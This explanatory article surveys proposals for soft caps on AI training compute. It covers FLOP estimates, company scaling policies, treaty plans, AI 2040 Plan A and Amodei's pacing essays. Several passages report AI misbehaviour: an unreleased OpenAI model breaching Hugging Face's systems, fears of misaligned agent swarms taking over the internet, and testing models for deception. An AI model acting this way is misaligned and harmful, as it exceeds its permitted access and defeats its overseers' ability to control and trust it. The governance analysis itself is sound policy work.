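# Soft caps on AI model size that are lifted once safety is independently verified

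## What a soft cap on AI scale is

A soft cap on AI scale is a default limit on how large an AI model anyone may train, with a rule for raising it once independent checkers have confirmed that going further is safe and secure. The term is a descriptive label, and people who make such proposals tend to speak of compute caps, rolling thresholds, conditional treaties or pacing. They disagree about what to measure and who should do the checking, among other things, but they agree that the evidence must come before the larger model.

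### Measuring the size of a model

The systems in question are neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents. A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains it on training data, mostly text split into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text very well and can also translate, write programs and answer exam questions.

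A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

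The six has a simple origin. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as making the prediction did, which adds another 4. So a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10¹¹), trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³), needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

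If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a data centre with 20,000 such chips would take about 87 days to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers choose the inputs that determine a run's total compute before they start, so they can tell in advance whether it will exceed a limit. This matters because a cap has to apply before the model exists.

For the many recent models that use only part of the network for each token, the rule counts only the parameters in use. It also leaves out everything after pre-training, the main training run. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for what to include, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while EU law also counts fine-tuning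 and generating synthetic data. The choice now matters in practice. When OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026, the job it kept on hold was its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A soft cap limits FLOP because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in which a model's loss (the amount of error in its predictions) falls fairly smoothly as training compute, parameters and data increase together. Developers acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

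A model's practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues in reply that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If dangerous abilities can arrive abruptly, tests on today's model are a poor guide to one ten times larger, which strengthens the case for pausing to test before each increase in scale. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models over time.

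### The four parts

A soft cap has a default limit, a condition for lifting it, a verifier, and an authority that raises the limit. Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. This default limit applies to everybody, even if nobody has found a particular model to be dangerous. The developer of the 6 × 10²⁵ model may go ahead, but a successor with twice the parameters and twice the tokens would need 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so its developer has to wait until the authority raises the limit.

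The lifting condition sets out what somebody must show, and to what standard, before the cap can be lifted. It might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. A verifier, who must be independent of the developer, examines the evidence and reports whether the condition holds. The authority, perhaps a regulator or a treaty body, has the legal power to act on that report, for example by raising the limit to 3 × 10²⁶, and is accountable for the decision. One organisation could do both jobs.

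A soft cap applies by default, so a company may not exceed it until somebody shows that doing so is safe. If the evidence is thin or the tests are inconclusive, the limit stays in place. Most regulation instead lets a company proceed until somebody finds a problem. Supporters see this difference as the purpose of the cap. Critics can fairly answer that nobody may ever be able to supply the evidence, in which case the cap would be permanent in practice.

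A soft cap involves two kinds of verification that are easy to confuse. Safety verification means checking whether a model, or a planned model, meets the condition for lifting the cap. Compliance verification means checking whether anyone is training or running AI above the cap. They require mostly different skills, since safety verification depends on access to models and the people who build them, while compliance verification depends on knowledge of chips, data centres and electricity use. Success at one doesn't help with the other, so a regulator could know the location of every large chip in the country and still have no idea whether the next model is safe.

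Safety is also distinct from security, which here means protecting a model's weights and methods against theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. Even a convincing demonstration that a model behaves well behind its developer's safeguards would mean little if a thief could copy the weights and remove those safeguards. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, writes in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals to governments, that a model fit to deploy is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". OpenAI also lists "security measures" among its safeguards, but uses the term for limits on what its own AI systems can reach. That concern became pressing after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A condition for lifting the cap would have to cover both protection against theft and limits on the model's own access.

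### Origins in 2023

Early in 2023, OpenAI, which would itself have to obey any cap, proposed both independent review and a limit on growth in compute. *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. It mostly argued for releasing steadily stronger systems and learning from their use. But it also said that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. OpenAI did not make the limit depend on the outcome of the review. A soft cap roughly combines the two by lifting the limit once an independent review has verified safety.

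On 22 March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which quoted that sentence and added, "We agree. That point is now." The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

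The pause the letter called for resembled a soft cap, but it had a fixed term, whereas a soft cap stays in place until there is evidence of safety, whether that takes weeks or decades. The letter did set a default limit, defined by reference to GPT-4 instead of a number of FLOP. The signatories also wanted outside experts to oversee new safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which resembles a lifting condition. But the laboratories could have met the letter's central demand by pausing for six months without producing any protocols.

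OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested an agreement to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. It also proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and test them against safety standards. Such a body could serve as both the verifier and the authority for a soft cap. But a yearly rate would let frontier capability rise on schedule whatever the inspectors found, unless each year's increase depended on their findings.

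### Hard caps, reporting thresholds and approval before release

A hard cap has no built-in procedure for raising it in response to evidence of safety. A short forum post, *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, proposes limiting models to a couple of hundred billion parameters and writing the limit into the software that developers use to train them. It argues that a model of about that size could do nearly everything people need. One reply disputed this with an objection that applies to hard caps in general. It said that raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent could prevent industrial accidents and bad medical advice, so opponents could argue, with some justification, that the limit was killing people, and keeping the rules in place would take unwavering counter-pressure. A soft cap faces the same complaint, but its supporters can point to what a developer must show in order to go further, whereas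 the only recourse under a hard cap is to repeal it.

Reporting thresholds are far more common than caps, and readers often mistake them for caps because both are measured in FLOP. A reporting threshold adds to a developer's duties but doesn't limit the size of its models. The best known is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the worked example is six times over the threshold, so its developer would have these duties, but after meeting them it could train another model ten times larger.

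Advocates of compute thresholds intend them to prompt a closer look at a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", since compute is only a rough guide to danger. The first working example was in a US executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do had become law.

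Requiring approval before release is closer to a soft cap, because someone can refuse it. The usual comparison is to aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted frontier models to be tested and audited as airplanes are, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay is more cautious than the aviation comparison suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to engage at least one independent evaluator and test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could amplify the other three. The framework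 offers several options for blocking models. Under the main one, an agency could act only after one of four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The violations include a missing report, an evaluator without enough access, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, forbid the company to deploy further models until it fixes the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

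So a developer whose paperwork is complete does not need permission to release a model. This is a power to block releases, not a requirement that they be approved. It is still stronger than what OpenAI had proposed eight days earlier, under which the outside evaluator cannot block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes.

Neither version limits training, and nor would a full licensing scheme for releases. This matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves can steal it, and the model that got into Hugging Face's systems was an unreleased one. Amodei allows that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he thinks it would be a mistake to legislate for that now. An advocate of soft caps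 will answer that a limit on training must be in place before the dangerous run begins. The disagreement is partly about how much warning there will be.

### What companies have promised

On paper, the policies most similar to a soft cap are those that AI companies have written for themselves. These "if-then" policies require certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. For instance, if a model could significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company must harden it against misuse and theft. Some policies also commit the company to halting development until the safeguards are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, found twelve such policies in March 2025, of which seven included conditions for halting development.

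Those promises have since become weaker, most clearly at Anthropic. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

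Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, keeps a promise to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and it will delay until it can too. Outside these situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

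The company argues that a pause by one developer could leave everyone less safe, because the danger depends on what all developers do. If the others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The middle step is weak because it relies on a prediction about what rivals would do. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before the prediction could be tested. A pause by the leading company would also slow the frontier itself, which is presumably why Anthropic kept the promise for when it has a clear lead. Even if every step holds, the argument counts only against one developer stopping alone, not against a limit on all developers at once. Anthropic agrees, writing that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably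 for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework set two limits, both based on a model's risk rating with safeguards in place. The company would release only models rated "medium" risk or below, and would develop further only those rated "high" or below. In April 2025 it relaxed the rule on release. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The rule on development changed less. The revised *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk if a model reaches the Critical level during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

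A real case arose under that clause in August 2026. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach, and with early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. It also began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. By the end of that month, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

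This is evidence that a developer can stop, to its own disadvantage, and resume in stages as safeguards improve. But OpenAI itself judged the safeguards and chose the length of the pause, and its competitors were free to carry on. Similarly, outside reviewers comment on Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances, but its chief executive and a designated member of staff make the final decision. An if-then policy can contain a good condition for lifting a cap, but it lacks an independent verifier and an authority that the company cannot overrule.

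### A limit with no stated condition

The definition is harder to apply to a law that sets a cap and lets an agency raise it "as it sees fit". Such a law has a default limit and an authority, but it is unclear whether these are enough to make it a soft cap.

One can argue that it is. The agency would surely ask about safety before changing the cap, and written criteria become outdated. Amodei reports, from experience with Anthropic's own policy, that when requirements are a fixed list, nearly all the compliance effort tends to go to items that turn out not to matter, while the list omits some of the largest risks. Discretion would let the agency avoid this problem.

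An agency allowed to raise the cap "as it sees fit" might do so because of safety evidence, but it could equally do so because a foreign rival had moved ahead or a company had lobbied well. It could also refuse indefinitely without giving a reason. Developers would not know what to show, and verifiers would have no standard to measure a model against. This is better called a discretionary cap and treated separately, because soft caps are meant to tie the limit to safety evidence and this rule does not. The condition for raising a soft cap need not be precise, however. "A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" is loose, but an outsider could still judge that the agency had applied it wrongly, which is impossible under "as it sees fit". A workable test for borderline proposals is therefore whether an outsider could judge a decision to be wrong under the stated condition.

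Two proposals from November 2026 resemble a soft cap. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it falls as loss falls, so this limit would apply to the result of scaling rather than the FLOP used. A week later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

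A limit that rises only after safeguards are in place may be a soft cap, depending on who inspects the safeguards and who can refuse to raise the limit. If the laboratories do both themselves, the limit is an if-then policy shared by several laboratories, not a soft cap.

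## Proposals that hold AI scale down until safety is shown

Of five recent plans to slow the growth of the most powerful AI so that safety work can keep up, a couple are soft caps and the rest come close. They come from the head of a campaigning nonprofit, a forum post, three researchers who work on treaties, a team of forecasters and the chief executive of Anthropic. When nobody can tell whether the next model is safe, some of the plans would make the developer wait and others would let it continue.

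### Aguirre's limits on training and running

Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes two limits on computation to keep anyone from building superintelligence. Training a model could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP, and running an AI system could use at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

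The training limit is about 17 times the compute of the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier example. The running limit applies to a whole system of connected networks, so it covers many copies of a model working together. A network with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP to process one token, so a system at the limit could process 100 million tokens per second. That would take about 250,000 of the chips from the earlier example. The running limit is presumably meant to stop developers from compensating for the training limit by running a huge number of copies very fast.

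Aguirre calls these limits "hard" because they should be unambiguous and enforceable, not because they should be permanent. Both numbers are starting points, "adjustable as appropriate". He chose compute because it is easy to count and because only a few companies supply the chips, whereas software can be sent across borders for free. He also wants the limit to apply before training because, he argues, a developer that has spent a fortune on a system will face enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it.

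*Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* sort AI systems into five risk tiers. Below the compute caps, a system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has: strong autonomy, strong generality, and strong intelligence, which means matching human experts at what it does best. GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only in intelligence. A system with none of the properties faces no requirements. If it has one, it may need a safety case before deployment, depending on its use. If it has two, the developer must also register the training run and later pass independent audits. A system with all three is what Aguirre means by AGI, and a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts. Any model that exceeds either cap falls into the top tier, where training and deployment are "prohibited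 pending international agreed lift of compute cap".

Under this scheme, a developer can therefore build AGI by satisfying its own government. But to use more compute than the cap allows, it has to wait until the countries in the agreement raise the limit for everyone, however good its safety case is.

That agreement comes at the end of a four-stage path:

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there.
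2. Within about a year, US regulators require developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers must also build in controls, so that any large cluster needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to go on computing.
3. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips negotiate a treaty. It creates an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and members use export controls to keep the best hardware from countries that stay out.
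4. The chips report their use directly to the agency. The agency agrees limits with the member states, and those limits become law in each of them.

The agency may then lower the cap if better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raise the cap if it considers this safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

That phrase is the condition for lifting the cap, and its effect depends on how strictly the agency reads it. A strict reading makes the plan a soft cap, but the cap would stay where it is for a long time because nobody today can come close to proving that a general-purpose network will behave safely. Aguirre may well be content with that, since he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. But the word "say" makes proof an example of what might be enough, not a requirement. On a loose reading, the agency could raise the cap whenever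 its members found it advisable, and outsiders would have no standard by which to call the decision wrong, so the cap would be close to discretionary.

In the first stage, the US government would also tell other countries that it may lift its own pause if they do not take similar steps. This is sensible bargaining, but until a treaty exists, the limit could rise because China refused to cooperate, even if nobody had learned anything about whether larger models were safe.

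Aguirre doesn't expect the caps to work indefinitely. He writes that over a decade, cheaper hardware will make them harder to maintain, and new algorithms may require tighter limits or make compute a poor thing to limit. He wants the caps mainly because they would provide time and control.

### A cap that rises on New Year's Day

Aguirre gives no date by which the cap might go up. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a forum post, schedules the increase through a yearly cycle that every frontier company would have to follow. It starts from the view that a rush to superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe, but that stopping AI development indefinitely is unacceptable.

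Before the year begins, each company files a plan with a regulator describing how it expects its new model to behave and what would make the company halt training. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum model size, measured in FLOP or parameters, and training starts. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as having arrived at the same time, so a company gains nothing by finishing early. The regulator spends the second half of the year testing the models, partly with secret tests. Rival companies also get limited access so they can try to show that a competitor's model is unsafe. On 31 December the regulator approves for sale the models that behaved as predicted and showed no sign of deception, misalignment or unsafe behaviour.

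If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does. This is a proper condition for lifting the cap, and it puts the burden of proof on the claim that larger models are safe, as a soft cap requires. If the tests are inconclusive, the regulator approves nothing and the limit stays.

The condition is weaker than it looks, though, because one approved model is enough to raise the limit for the whole industry. If four companies submit models and three of the models fail, the next size still becomes legal on schedule, and the proposal doesn't stop the three companies from training at that size. They would have to submit their new plans to the regulator in advance, but the post sets no conditions on those plans based on the earlier failure. A stricter version could raise the limit only for companies whose last model had passed.

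A second doubt concerns timing. The cycle is meant to give alignment researchers time to study each generation of models and build tests from it before the next generation arrives. But if the limit rises every year, companies may start training the larger models the day after the regulator approves the smaller ones. Researchers would then have about six months with the approved models before the larger ones came in for testing, and no time with them before training of the larger ones began. The post doesn't specify how often the limit should rise, so a regulator could fix this with a two-year cycle.

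The whole proposal also depends on an assumption, which the post states openly, that tests designed around one generation of models will work well on the next. That is reasonable if abilities grow smoothly and the steps are small, but it would fail for a sudden jump like the one that early versions of GPT-3 made in arithmetic.

The regulator would both verify safety and decide whether to approve a model. To keep it in check, the post suggests a board like that of the US Federal Reserve, strict deadlines, and rules that make staff sell relevant investments. The regulator would have no say over how people use a model after approval, much as doctors in the United States can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. Models two or three generations old would need no oversight, which is supposed to guarantee that companies face nothing worse than delay. But if no model passed for ten years,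 no generation would become old enough to be exempt, and the guarantee would fail. One commenter expected a similar outcome, arguing that a model close to superintelligence will always be at least somewhat dangerous and that a regulator with the power to wait will use it.

The plan relies on access to the American market for enforcement. The argument is that a frontier training run costs so much that developers would be foolish to build a model they could not sell in the United States. Foreign drug companies already abandon drugs that the US regulator would reject, even when their own regulators would approve them. Foreign AI developers would therefore follow the American timetable without a treaty, and light regulation after approval would keep the market attractive.

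This works on companies that want to sell their models, but the commenter who feared an endless wait also pointed out that a laboratory on the verge of a breakthrough might go ahead without intending to submit the model and use it internally. The post concedes that its proposal doesn't regulate dangerous behaviour during training, or risks from models that use far less compute than the frontier. It defends the second gap by arguing that regulators can probably measure compute and run tests, but probably can't recognise an important new algorithm.

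### The conditional treaty and the burden of proof

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and outlines its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would apply to civilian and military models above a compute threshold. The paper gives no number for the threshold. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise it. Thresholds in the earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

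Above the threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their security and management. The institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, would have access to its inner workings, and could also demand a safety case. The member states would be responsible for enforcing any pause.

The treaty outline is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests a soft cap where the developer must persuade them. But the next sentence requires a pause only when the institutes determine that a model does pose an unacceptable risk, in which case member states must ensure that its development pauses. The outline attaches no consequence to a model the institutes are unsure about. As written, it lets development start without permission and continue until someone finds a danger, which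 reverses the burden of proof in a soft cap.

Suppose that the institutes have run every test they know and put the chance that a model is unacceptably dangerous at 20 percent. A regulator who raises a cap only when that chance is below 1 percent would hold the model back, while one who stops development only when it is above 50 percent would let it continue. The two would agree about a model at 0.1 percent or 80 percent, but they would disagree about any model between 1 and 50 percent. With present methods, many frontier models are probably in that range.

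Weak safety tests widen the gap between a soft cap and the conditional treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody knows how to make evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes to a test's wording can change the results considerably. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Weak tests make a soft cap more restrictive, because no developer can produce the evidence needed to lift it, and make the treaty less protective, because no institute can produce the evidence needed to stop models from growing.

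Luca Righetti, whose argument the review describes, points out another limitation of tests for dangerous abilities. A model that can't do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes the test isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer questions about biology, for example, without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends more demanding tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help, since these might persuade a government to act. Who has the burden of proof hardly matters while models fail the easy tests, but it decides the outcome once they pass, because the results then show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

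Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove that a model is dangerous. In another proposal covered by the review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to give affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in high-risk industries. A good argument for their view is that the developer knows far more about its model than any outsider. Having to prove safety gives it a reason to investigate and share what it finds, whereas leaving the institutes to prove danger gives it a reason to avoid looking closely for problems. Miotti and Wasil would ideally want developers to explain how their systems reach conclusions, but they concede that developers cannot currently do this. They would accept a broader assessment showing that risk is below a certain level.

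The permissive default cannot turn into a permanent ban just for lack of evidence, and governments may be more willing to sign a treaty that leaves their companies unrestricted until something is visibly wrong. Scholefield and colleagues themselves suspect that people will respond only to evidence of concrete harm.

The treaty could also become a soft cap without any change to its wording if the institutes demanded a safety case for every model above the threshold and treated an unconvincing one as a finding of unacceptable risk. The text allows both steps but doesn't require either, so an institute in one country could run a soft cap while an institute in another waited for proof of harm. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, also in the review, is clearer because it would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

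### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario about how the United States and China might avoid a race to superintelligence. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the race ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group calls the new scenario Plan A and offers it as a positive alternative. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, and the plan delays it by ten years.

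*A short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide, describes a scenario in which the two governments strike a deal in 2029. Countries then declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops all new training runs. Inspectors check this, probably by confirming that data centres only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though not the weights.

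Once training resumes, the plan mainly limits the speed of AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, lists a ban on rapid intelligence explosions as one of the plan's four principles. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Under the ban, progress would continue at roughly its historical pace.

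The condition for relaxing the limit changes as the scenario goes on. The opening pause ends once the governments have agreed on a transparency regime and can enforce it, which could happen before anyone knows whether a larger model would be safe. After that, research continues by default and stops only if someone objects. All parties can see each other's research, and if one dislikes what another is doing, they discuss it and may agree on a ban. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a body called the Consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use.

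Near the end, Plan A shifts the burden of proof to those who want to build stronger systems. It calls for developing honest, cooperative AI systems that match top human experts, then having vast numbers of them work on aligning anything stronger. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the plan permits a pause to continue indefinitely if they don't solve the problem. People hand over control only when they are certain that the systems are fully aligned. Plan A's soft cap is therefore very strict, but it applies at the step to superintelligence rather than to each earlier increase in scale.

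It is defensible to wait until AI is more capable before demanding proof of safety. Demanding it at every step slows progress at low levels of capability, where mistakes are survivable, and the AI Futures Project would rather spend the time later, when better AI systems can help with the research. But the early steps may be less survivable than they look. The most concerning failure, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, is a harmful design that gets through all the safeguards.

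A simpler proposal is to halt AI development indefinitely. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S, and its best-known version is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group's main argument against it is that treaties end. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and if a halt on AI collapsed after a similar time, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. A long halt also gives secret projects more time to succeed. The group admits that the choice depends on how stable a deal between the United States and China would be and how much early scaling helps with safety, both of which are uncertain. It also says the best versions of Plan S would allow development to resume after several years of planning, which makes them similar to a soft cap.

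Forethought, a research organisation, objects that Plan A builds up the conditions for the intelligence explosion it is trying to prevent. Under the plan, more and more companies and countries acquire large amounts of compute throughout the 2030s. The techniques that the Consortium has banned are public, so a defector could adopt all of them almost at once, and one secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. To deter this, Plan A would build each side's new data centres where the rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. It assumes that the owner would destroy its chips before letting the other side have them. A plan that depends on this needs a very good condition for lifting its limits, because a mistake late in the process would leave little time to correct it.

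### Amodei's pacing essays

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not specify when these tools should be used to slow development. Two months later, Dario Amodei adopted the statement's phrase.

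Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

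His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

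Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His proposal had the beginnings of a lifting condition and a verifier, but it was not a soft cap because it had no default limit and no authority that could refuse to lift one.

The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), goes much further. It outlines a US law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. In June he thought it was too early to legislate for anything stricter than blocking releases, but he now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well.

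The parts of this law would work quite differently. Under the passage on blocking, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the government could act against models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", following a well-defined administrative process. This has the same structure as the conditional treaty, in that the developer carries on until someone in government finds the risk.

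The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. It covers this internal use, which *Rolling Thresholds* does not. But unless an agency extends the waiting period, it ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has found, so the company does not have to show that the model is safe.

To pace development, Amodei wants capability thresholds that no company's model may pass, in training or in use, "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is a soft cap in outline, with the thresholds as the default limit and the improvements as the condition for lifting it. Licensed testers and embedded evaluators could verify the improvements, and a government agency would decide whether to lift the limit. A developer with no improvements to show could not proceed, so missing evidence would hold a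 model back.

The outline leaves "corresponding" undefined, so someone would still have to specify which safeguards go with which threshold. A capability limit also creates a timing problem that a FLOP limit avoids, because a developer finds out what a model can do only by training it. A rule against training models past a threshold would either rely on forecasts or stop the run after the model had crossed the threshold.

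Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. No outsider's finding would change the length of either delay, so both are pauses rather than caps. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though it thinks its model somewhat understates the effect.

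Amodei still rejects any general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that the risks can become very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei doesn't argue for this optimism. How long the cap lasts depends on whether the optimism is justified. If good engineering and moderate caution are enough, developers will meet the lifting condition fairly quickly and the cap will delay them by months. Otherwise, an honest evaluator will keep refusing to lift the cap, and Amodei's law would lead to the long halt that he considers infeasible.

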